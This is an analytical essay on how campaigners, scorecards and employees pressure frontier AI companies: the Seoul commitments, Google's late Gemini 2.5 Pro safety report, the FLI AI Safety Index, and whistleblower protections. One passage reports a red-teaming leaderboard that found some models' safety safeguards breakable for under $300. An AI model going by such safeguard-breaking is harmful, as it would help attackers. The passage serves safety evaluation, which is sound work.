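At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and companies outside the United States such as Zhipu in China, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Samsung in South Korea. Four more companies joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

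The full text appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Each framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how the company had chosen them, and give examples. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below its thresholds.

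That last promise is strongly worded, but each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. A company may also change its approach as long as it publicly explains why. By July 2026, four signatories had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

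The deadline was much easier to enforce because anyone could check whether a company had published a framework by the time the French summit opened on 10 February 2025. Johnston's very small group, The Midas Project, checked this and graded the frameworks in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not fulfilled every component of their promise to two governments. Six companies received an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, used the tracker as its evidence in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), which divided the ten into four companies that had partially complied and six that had fallen short.

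The tracker has a weaker case when it judges the quality of the frameworks. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague in all of them, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft. Meta's framework offered certain security measures only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Under that wording, a company could drop a safeguard it later found too expensive without breaking its promise. The Midas Project called such a framework bad, but critics can't easily call it a breach, because the Seoul text doesn't specify how strict a framework has to be.

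Some of these promises now have legal backing. In December 2025, xAI issued a version of its framework that it described as complying with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (xAI, 2025). Critics who find fault with that version can now cite the law as well as the promise made in Seoul.

### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The longest public attempt to enforce one of these promises by criticism began on 25 March 2025, when Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a safety report. Google advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", which made it hard to argue that the White House promise, which covered models beyond the state of the art, did not apply. OpenAI did make that argument about GPT-4.1 the same year, declining to publish a safety report on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model" (Nolan, 2025, *British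 lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

Google's first defence was about another part of the trigger, what counts as a release. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told a reporter that the model was an "experimental" release, that Google had already run the safety tests, and that it would publish a report with the production launch. But TIME noted that Google had just made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, Google's excuse was a sign that a norm existed.

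Google published a short model card, the document in which it reports on a model's safety, on 16 April, 22 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with detailed results, concluding that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking. The document mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated in May, said that a full technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. Nolan reported that a longer document seemed to have come out in late June.

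PauseAI, which wants a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, assesses Google against individual Seoul commitments in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. It accuses the company of violating the spirit of the first, on assessing risks before deployment, because Google's first report came late and didn't mention outside testing. It also accuses Google of explicitly violating the eighth, which requires companies to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models. Nolan and Kahn had asked Google whether the British or American government's testers had examined the model, and Google had not answered.

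PauseAI based its charge of an explicit breach on the eighth Seoul commitment, the clause that best supported it. The first commitment requires companies to assess risks and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and Google could have done both without publishing anything. The eighth allows a company to involve no outsiders but requires it to explain that. Google still had two possible defences. The Seoul text sets no deadline for the explanation, and it refers to a company's models in general, so a company could argue that one account of its usual practice is enough. The charge is therefore plausible but open to dispute.

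On 30 June PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office. It had expected more than 100 people, and its *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) calls the event its biggest yet. PauseAI volunteers also emailed their members of parliament to ask them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. The letter came out on 29 August, signed by 60 parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. Three more signed later.

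The signatories of PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timeline for its safety reports, and state for every release which government agencies and other outsiders tested the model and when. These terms would have tightened the wording of the original promise so that Google could no longer call a public release experimental or put off its report indefinitely.

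Other companies also fell short. xAI had published no safety report for its Grok 4 model, released in July, and OpenAI's report on its Deep Research tool had come 22 days late. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that the group concentrated on Google because it was close by. Miller also thought voluntary commitments were "just not working" and wanted regulation instead. The campaign could therefore help PauseAI whether or not Google gave in, either by making the promise more meaningful or by strengthening the case for a law.

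A Google spokesperson said the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models underwent rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, and others. But Google also gave TIME details it had declined to give reporters in April. It named three outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and said it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute only after the public release, so the institute's findings can't have influenced the decision to release it. That disclosure was arguably more damaging than the late report, and it came out only because journalists and campaigners had kept asking for five months.

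Google did better with its next major release, Gemini 3 Pro. A commenter on the blog thezvi noted that Google published the safety results with the model in November 2025, instead of a month later. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google, 2025) includes sections on external testing, but identifies the testers of chemical, biological and nuclear risks only as "third party evaluator(s)". The following month, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) named the same three companies as testers of Google DeepMind's models, including Gemini 3, and announced a wider research agreement with the institute.

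PauseAI and the parliamentarians may deserve some of the credit for this change. Google says it had finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro before the release, so publishing the results sooner would have taken little extra effort, and even mild pressure could have been enough. But nothing Google has published links the change to the letter, and new legal requirements also gave developers a reason to publish. The campaigners did not ask Google to hold back a model until outsiders had finished testing it, which would have been a much bigger demand.

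## Public scorecards of company safety

PauseAI spent months holding one company to one promise. A public scorecard grades several companies against the same list of safety practices, so it covers much of the industry at once. The most prominent is probably the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, has published four editions of the index since December 2024.

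### How a grade is supposed to work

Most people who could put pressure on an AI company can't easily judge its safety practices. A business customer comparing three models would have to read hundreds of pages of technical reports that follow no common format, and would still not know which practices are normal in the industry. If someone else reads the reports and publishes grades, the customer can compare the companies quickly.

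According to its summary, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) aims at "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards", because competition may otherwise reward profit over safety. In the concession condition, a scorecard raises p, the chance that criticism does damage, by giving critics a simple fact to repeat. It also offers the top company a small reward, and a company that changes nothing can drop in the ranking when a rival improves. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, hopes for a "race to the top". An employee who wants more money for outside testing can point to a competitor's better grade.

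Rankings suit journalists. The institute encouraged coverage of its ranking in July 2025 with a press release that Hardin (2025) headlined *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*. In December, Kulp (2025) reported in Fortune's *It's 'kind of jarring'* that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst grades possible. Reporters can also get a ranking wrong. An AFP story on the 2026 edition, eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, swapped the places of two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

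Ranking first can bring a company bad publicity. In *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Krishan (2026) used Anthropic's top grade to introduce a story about the reported link between the company's technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. Similarly, King and McDonnell found that a good reputation made firms more attractive targets for boycotts.

### The Summer 2026 edition

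The latest edition covers nine companies. The institute chose them mainly from a public leaderboard of model quality, and also wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. It compared them on 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment, including which dangerous abilities a company tests for and whether outsiders test too (6 indicators)
- current harms, including safety benchmarks, serious incidents and military use (9)
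- safety frameworks (4)
- existential safety, meaning plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities (4)
- governance and accountability, including company structure and protection for whistleblowers (4)
- information sharing, including technical disclosures, voluntary commitments and positions on regulation (10)

Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain, though not every expert graded every domain. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit.

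The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain. A company's overall score is the unweighted average of its six domain scores. The score must reach a letter's value to earn that letter, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+, just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-.

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
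|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
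| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three failing companies come from the United States, China and France. The leading companies scored no higher than C+ for risk assessment, partly because no company had run a human uplift trial on the model under review. Such a trial measures whether access to the model helps people do something dangerous, such as plan a biological attack. Almost no company had let independent experts review its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that the testing did not finish until after a period of broad use inside the company.

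Companies got their lowest grades in existential safety. The institute says in its key findings that no company "exceeds C-" in this domain, and Krishan repeated the figure. But the top grade is D+ in all three places where the row appears in the full report. The claim is literally true, since a D+ doesn't exceed a C-, but it makes the leading companies sound better than they are. The report also wrongly gives OpenAI's overall grade as C+ once in the text. The table correctly gives it as C, because C+ begins at 2.3 and OpenAI scored lower.

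The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three leading companies, which scored above F for their research and their support of outside researchers. One reviewer objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention".

### Which changes in grade mean something

A reader who wants to know whether companies are improving has four editions to compare, but the institute kept changing the test.

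| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Survey replies | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | 2 | 2.13 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | 3 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | 5 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | 5 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

The largest gains came between the first two editions, but they are the hardest to interpret because the institute replaced much of the indicator list for the second. OpenAI's rise from 1.32 to 2.10 may be due as much to the new indicators as to anything OpenAI did.

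DeepSeek's scores give reason to be cautious about the next two editions too. The company received 0.37 in July 2025, 1.02 that December and 0.47 the following July. A company's safety practices are unlikely to improve that much in five months and then deteriorate almost as far in seven. Between July and December 2025, the institute replaced some benchmarks, added indicators on voluntary commitments, and brought in two more reviewers, one based in Beijing. The reviewers also received a briefing on Chinese regulation, which may have made them more forgiving of a company that publishes little.

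The last two editions are the fairest to compare, because the institute kept all 35 indicators and added only two, both under current harms, and six reviewers served on both panels. Even between these editions, small changes in score mean very little. OpenAI fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which lowered its grade from C+ to C and gave it a downward arrow on the scorecard. Google DeepMind fell by more than twice as much but got no arrow, because its grade stayed at C.

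One reviewer could have raised OpenAI's overall grade to a C+. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one had given OpenAI a B there instead of a C, the domain average would have risen by a seventh of a point and the overall score by a sixth of that, about 0.024. This would have taken OpenAI to roughly 2.30, where C+ begins. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

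Larger changes are more informative, especially when they match something a company did. Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32 after it published a more detailed safety framework and answered the survey for the first time. xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65 after it stopped answering the survey. The existential-safety grades are also fairly easy to interpret because they have barely changed. No company has scored above D+ in that domain in any edition, even though the indicators have changed.

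### How weights reorder companies

Averaging the six domains equally is a choice about what matters, even though it looks neutral. If reviewers weight the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four on existential safety counts for about 4% of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing counts for less than 2%. Someone who thinks loss of control is by far the greatest danger would want the existential safety indicators to count for much more.

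The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), published domain scores to two decimal places, so readers can recalculate the results with different weights. It ranked xAI fifth and Meta last.

| Domain | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| Current harms | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| Safety frameworks | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Existential safety | 0.35 | 0.17 |
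| Governance | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Transparency and communication | 2.23 | 0.00 |
| Average of all six | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Average without transparency | 0.45 | 0.80 |

(The institute's published average for Meta is 0.65, slightly below what its domain scores give.)

xAI came out ahead only because of the transparency domain, where reviewers praised it for supporting SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. They marked Meta down because its leaders had dismissed talk of extreme risks. Yet Meta had tested its model for some dangerous abilities before release, while xAI had published no substantial tests at all. With equal weights, transparency counts for about 17% of the total. If it counted for less than about 13%, with the other five domains sharing the rest equally, Meta would have ranked above xAI. Whether a company deserves more credit for testing its model or for supporting a safety law is a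 question of judgement, and the average hides the institute's answer to it.

Letter grades also hide differences between scores. In the 2026 table, Alibaba Cloud's letter grades match or beat Z.ai's in every domain, but it ranks one place lower, by a hundredth of a point. This is possible because different scores can earn the same letter.

### Narrower scorecards

Other organisations avoid some of these problems by measuring less. SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates only companies' published safety frameworks, looking at how they identify risks, set thresholds, reduce risks and assign responsibility. The Future of Life Institute used the same four criteria and SaferAI's evidence for its own safety-frameworks domain, but left the scoring to its own panel. Because the two ratings share criteria and evidence, agreement between them about a company's framework is weaker confirmation than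 it looks.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), leaves even less to judgement. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. To score on one indicator, a company that collects training data from the web must name its crawler, the program that does the collecting, and explain how websites can opt out. Mistral scores 0 on this in Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* because its documentation describes only a program that visits pages for users of its chatbot. Anyone can check that score in a few minutes, unlike a reviewer's C- for governance.

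But a precise measure of disclosure can be of very little use for judging catastrophic risk. IBM, which is not a frontier developer, leads the Stanford index with 95 out of 100, while the average is 41. OpenAI ranks second of nine on the AI Safety Index, but last among the six companies that Stanford has scored every year since 2023. Much of the Stanford index concerns training data and basic facts such as a model's size, and OpenAI earned no points for basic information about its models.

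If two scorecards measure different things, such as training data disclosure and outside safety testing, a company can quote the one on which it scores better. A developer that wanted to do well on both would have to disclose its data and pay for the tests, and could reasonably ask its critics which they think matters more.

The Stanford team's scores are also hard to compare over time. The average fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but the team had also made several indicators stricter. Some companies' scores fell far enough to suggest that those companies did become more secretive. Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, while IBM and the AI company Writer improved under the same new rules.

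### Whether grading has changed what companies do

Tegmark told Axios in July 2026 that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and cited the number of companies taking part. In 2024 only xAI and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, engaged with the questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to support the project. Five companies answered in each of the last two editions.

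That is a real change, but it is weak evidence about safety. The institute rewards companies for answering. In 2024 it lowered the transparency score of companies that didn't answer by one grade step, and it still counts participation as one of the 37 indicators. Filling in a form is also among the easiest ways for a company to raise its grade. Companies have not generally become more willing to answer such requests. The share that agreed to prepare a report for the Stanford index fell from 74% to 30% between 2024 and 2025. Anthropic was among those that stopped, although it started answering the Future of Life Institute's survey the same year.

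A better test is whether companies followed the institute's advice. The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) listed improvements that each company could make "with relatively modest effort". It advised four companies to publish their full whistleblowing policies, and a year later one of them, Anthropic, had. xAI had finalized its draft safety framework, though the panel still gave it only a D. Z.ai had not published the framework it promised in Seoul, and DeepSeek had none either. The institute also asked every company for a first concrete plan, "however imperfect", for controlling the superhuman AI it hoped to build. In 2026 the reviewers found no credible plan at any of them.

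The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) made a more demanding request when it advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state safety laws. Seven months later, the reviewers still described both companies' attitude to safety regulation as relatively hostile. By then, the four highest-ranked companies had also weakened their pause commitments. On this record, companies have been more willing to publish documents than to accept limits on what they build or lobby for, much as the concession condition predicts.

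The Index may have had little influence even on the documents. Anthropic might have published its whistleblowing policy anyway, and the institute itself notes that five companies published or updated their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Nobody has run a controlled test, and there are too few frontier developers to grade some at random and compare them with similar ungraded ones. Researchers could instead choose a set of practices that are equally easy to adopt, put a random half of them on the Index, and see whether companies adopted those faster. A company's internal emails about its grade would also help, as would former employees' accounts of whether managers discussed it. Until someone produces such evidence, the main support for Tegmark's claim of influence is the word of the Index's own publisher.

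### An advocate as examiner

The Future of Life Institute is an advocate, not a neutral examiner. It published the pause letter and launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation early in 2026. Its reviewers include the founders of two advocacy groups, David Krueger of Evitable and Sneha Revanur of Encode. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The institute organised that statement, but the report's description of the indicator omits this.

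This indicator should be removed, but it probably has little effect on the results. If reviewers weigh all ten information-sharing indicators equally, it can change a company's overall score by at most about 0.07. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only company head to sign, and Z.ai still got a D for information sharing. The points for his signature might have decided whether Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud came fifth, since their scores differ by only 0.01.

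The institute's general outlook matters more. A panel worried about extinction will probably grade harshly, so the finding that no company deserves better than a C+ partly reflects the panel's standards. The ranking is less affected, because a reviewer who is equally strict with every company lowers all the scores together. Readers can also inspect the evidence, most of which the institute publishes with links to the original sources. The institute could answer the charge of bias more easily if it published each reviewer's grades, even without names, or invited a few experts who are less worried about extreme risks. If those experts ranked the companies in much the same order, the charge would be much weaker.

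### Open-weight models

Mistral, which came last, says the Index does not suit its approach. It releases open-weight models, which customers can download and modify, and it told Axios that customers can add whatever safety controls they need. It also said that having a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else is itself a risk.

The complaint has some merit. One indicator is whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and preventing this is very hard once customers have downloaded the model. In 2024 reviewers also criticised Meta just for releasing its models' weights. A critic could reply that releasing weights is a real danger and that a safety index should count it.

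But most of Mistral's failing grades have little to do with open weights. Mistral could keep releasing them and still publish the safety framework it promised in Seoul and answer the survey, which Tegmark says the institute asked it to do "many, many times". Z.ai, which also releases open models, did answer. On the Stanford index, the five open-weight developers outscored the eight others on average, so openness need not lower a company's grade on disclosure.

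Open-weight models do worse in tests of the models themselves. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Careful customers may add their own controls before using a model, as Mistral could argue, but someone who wants to misuse the model will leave them off.

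### Scoring what companies disclose

The most serious weakness of the AI Safety Index is that it mostly grades what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and often can't tell a secretive company from a careless one. The index does not grade how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose this. Wang and colleagues could also confirm less about this commitment than about any other. Reviewers also disagreed about how to interpret a lack of disclosure. Some found nothing to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there.

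The institute responds that the current-harms domain includes benchmark results and known incidents, which depend less on what a company chooses to publish. It calls the benchmarks a floor rather than a full picture. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly cautioned its business readers that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs.

The alternative is to test the models by attacking them. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI attacked four leading models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get each one to help reliably with chemical, biological or computer attacks. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300.

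Three weeks earlier, the AI Safety Index had given Google DeepMind and OpenAI the same C for current harms. Its reviewers had assessed the same Gemini model as FAR.AI, but an older OpenAI model. Customers who relied on that grade would not have known that one company's safeguards were much cheaper to break. FAR.AI's test covers only one kind of danger, and it can't show whether a company has a plan for controlling more advanced systems. But a company has to fix its safeguards to improve its result, and can't do so by writing a better policy document.

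## Employee letters, whistleblowing and resignations

A scorecard can grade what a company publishes and how its finished models behave. Employees know much of the rest, such as which tests the company skipped and how managers argued about the launch date. Some dangers may also appear while a company is still using a new model internally. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that outsiders may have no way to learn about these dangers unless an employee discloses them.

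Employees can also leave, and good researchers are hard to replace. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Managers pay more attention to a complaint from someone who might leave. But if the people who care most about a problem leave first, the organisation loses those most likely to complain about it. Loyalty, in Hirschman's account, makes people stay and try voice for longer. At an AI company, shares that employees receive only after staying for a set time also delay exit, but they don't encourage anyone to speak.

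People disagree about how hard these employees are to replace. *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), a Jacobin interview with JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, describes how tech workers had enormous leverage a few years ago but have lost much of it, especially because of AI. That is probably truer of ordinary programmers than of the few people who know how to train a frontier model. What employees know gives them a separate source of leverage, because even an engineer who can be replaced within a week may have seen something that would embarrass the company.

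### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which permanently forbade them to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, risked losing vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. OpenAI seems to have used such terms since 2017. Everyone known to have left before 2024 had signed, and so could not tell anyone about them. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders, sets out this history.

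Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, did not sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. He announced his resignation in April 2024 on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI. On 11 May he confirmed there that he had given up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Journalists later valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wanted to keep the right to speak about OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say.

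Six days later Kelsey Piper of Vox published an investigation of the agreements, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the clause, but Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it. OpenAI promised to drop non-disparagement terms from its standard exit agreement and to release former employees from theirs, unless the obligation was mutual. More than 500 people may have signed the agreements, but only five have said publicly that the company released them.

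OpenAI gave in about as fast as a company ever does, and the concession condition explains why. It lost almost nothing by dropping the clause, while keeping it would have angered its staff, who expected to leave one day and wanted to keep their shares. But the law that allowed such a contract did not change. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that AI companies can still use broad confidentiality agreements to deter most kinds of whistleblowing in most places.

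The open letter came out on 4 June, after OpenAI had backed down. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account while governments had no effective oversight of them. They said ordinary whistleblower protection would not help much, because it covers illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two of Google DeepMind. Five still worked at one of the two companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name, but the four at OpenAI signed anonymously, which suggests they did not feel safe being identified.

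The table compares the letter's four demands with what OpenAI had done by January 2026, according to AIWI's history and OpenAI's own summary, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

| Demand | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| No agreements against risk-related criticism, and no threats to equity | Dropped its non-disparagement terms in May 2024 |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Has run an anonymous hotline since April 2024. Its own departments handle the reports, and some may reach a board committee |
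| Freedom to raise concerns with the public too, as long as trade secrets stay protected | Says that rigorous debate is essential, but its summary spells out protection only for reports inside the company and to government agencies |
| No retaliation against people who publish risk-related confidential information after other channels have failed | Still forbids revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects |

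OpenAI has clearly met only the first demand, which it did before the letter appeared. The hotline also predates the letter. The fourth demand was the most far-reaching because it would have let employees decide when the company's own process had failed. The signatories tried to make it easier to accept by promising to use an adequate internal process first, once one existed.

The letter may have had more influence on OpenAI's decision in October 2024 to publish its whistleblowing policy, which made it the first frontier developer to do so. But the letter was one of several pressures on the company. By then, some of its employees had also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and five senators had written to Altman.

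At least one rival, Anthropic, had included similar terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. The norm has not spread much further. According to AIWI, early in 2026 only Anthropic got full marks from the Future of Life Institute for explicitly stating that no such agreement can stop an employee from reporting a safety concern. OpenAI and Google got seven out of ten, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba got zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

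### Publish Your Policies

An employee who is thinking of reporting a danger needs to know who will read the report and whether the company may punish its author. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only frontier developer whose whistleblowing policy was public. Through its campaign Publish Your Policies, AIWI asks the other developers to publish theirs. Its *AI Companies* sorts companies into levels. A company at Level 0 says only that it has a policy. At Level 1 it publishes the policy, and at Level 2 it also publishes results, such as how many reports it received, how it resolved them and what share of the people who made them have since left the company.

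AI companies could meet the demand to publish their whistleblowing policies without revealing trade secrets. Heineken and the chip-equipment maker ASML publish theirs, and just over half of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published statistics on cases. AIWI's interviews with insiders suggest that AI staff need this information. Many did not know or understand their employer's system, and one felt uncomfortable even asking about it. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who took part in whistleblowing training.

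Even so, the response has been limited, and no company has reached Level 2. Anthropic published a policy around the end of 2025, but AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes it as covering breaches of Anthropic's own safety framework. Early in 2026 AIWI listed OpenAI as the only major AI company that had published its full policy, and noted that Anthropic had promised to do the same. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published nothing. One company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch would not name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter.

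OpenAI replaced its three-page whistleblowing policy with a 13-page one in January 2026. AIWI had sent the company a detailed critique of the old policy, and found that the new one wholly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. The new policy makes AI safety concerns a separate category and commits OpenAI to acknowledging a report within two business days and sending an update within 30. But OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before the critique arrived, and a California law requiring an internal reporting process had just taken effect.

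The new policy doesn't follow the law closely, which hints that OpenAI wasn't simply complying with it. The policy leaves out several legal requirements, including monthly updates to the whistleblower and quarterly reports to directors, although OpenAI may do these without saying so. OpenAI does promise to check on some whistleblowers 30 to 45 days after closing a case, which answers AIWI's complaint that whistleblowers heard nothing back. The campaign may well have improved the details, but there is less reason to think it caused the revision.

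AIWI's campaign is more likely to have succeeded with Anthropic. Koch praised the company for publishing its whistleblowing policy without a scandal or direct pressure from a regulator, and AIWI had lobbied companies in private as well as in public. But the Future of Life Institute had asked for the same thing, and Anthropic had already supported the Californian law.

### What California's SB 53 protects

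California already had a strong whistleblower statute, which protects workers who report a violation of any law to the government or inside their company. But LawAI pointed out that the statute doesn't protect workers who report a danger when no law has been broken. For example, if a safety tester finds that a model can give very effective help to someone making a biological weapon, and the company legally releases it anyway, the statute doesn't protect the tester for reporting it.

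SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, closes part of this gap. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main rules for whistleblowers are these:

- It covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
- They may report to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to people inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate.
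- They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act.
- A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
- Companies may not use contracts or internal rules to prevent these reports, and may not retaliate.
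- The largest developers must run an anonymous internal channel.

If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed them anyway. Courts can also order a company to stop retaliating while a case continues.

Few of the people in this section could have relied on these protections. The Act does not protect someone who goes to the press or posts a warning online, which is how most of the well-known AI cases began. It also leaves out many staff, such as engineers who train models but have no responsibility for safety, even if they learn of a danger. Transformer notes that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed a year earlier, defined employees more broadly. The Act also covers only some kinds of incident. While SB 53 was still a draft, LawAI gave the example of a gap in which a model helps terrorists use conventional explosives, and the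 final list of incidents doesn't clearly cover that either.

Reporting internally can also expose employees to retaliation. AIWI cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The share is high partly because many people try internal channels first, but AIWI still advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before reporting internally.

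The Right to Warn letter may deserve modest credit for SB 53. The expert group whose report shaped the bill referred to the letter, though the earlier SB 1047 already contained whistleblower provisions. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would make restrictive confidentiality agreements unenforceable and let whistleblowers take their claims to open court, but it had not passed by early 2026.

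### Google's weapons pledge

Employees have also tried to decide what their company's AI is used for. The best-known case was in 2018, when Google staff opposed the company's work on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract. It then published AI principles in which it pledged not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

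Google removed the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained the change by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

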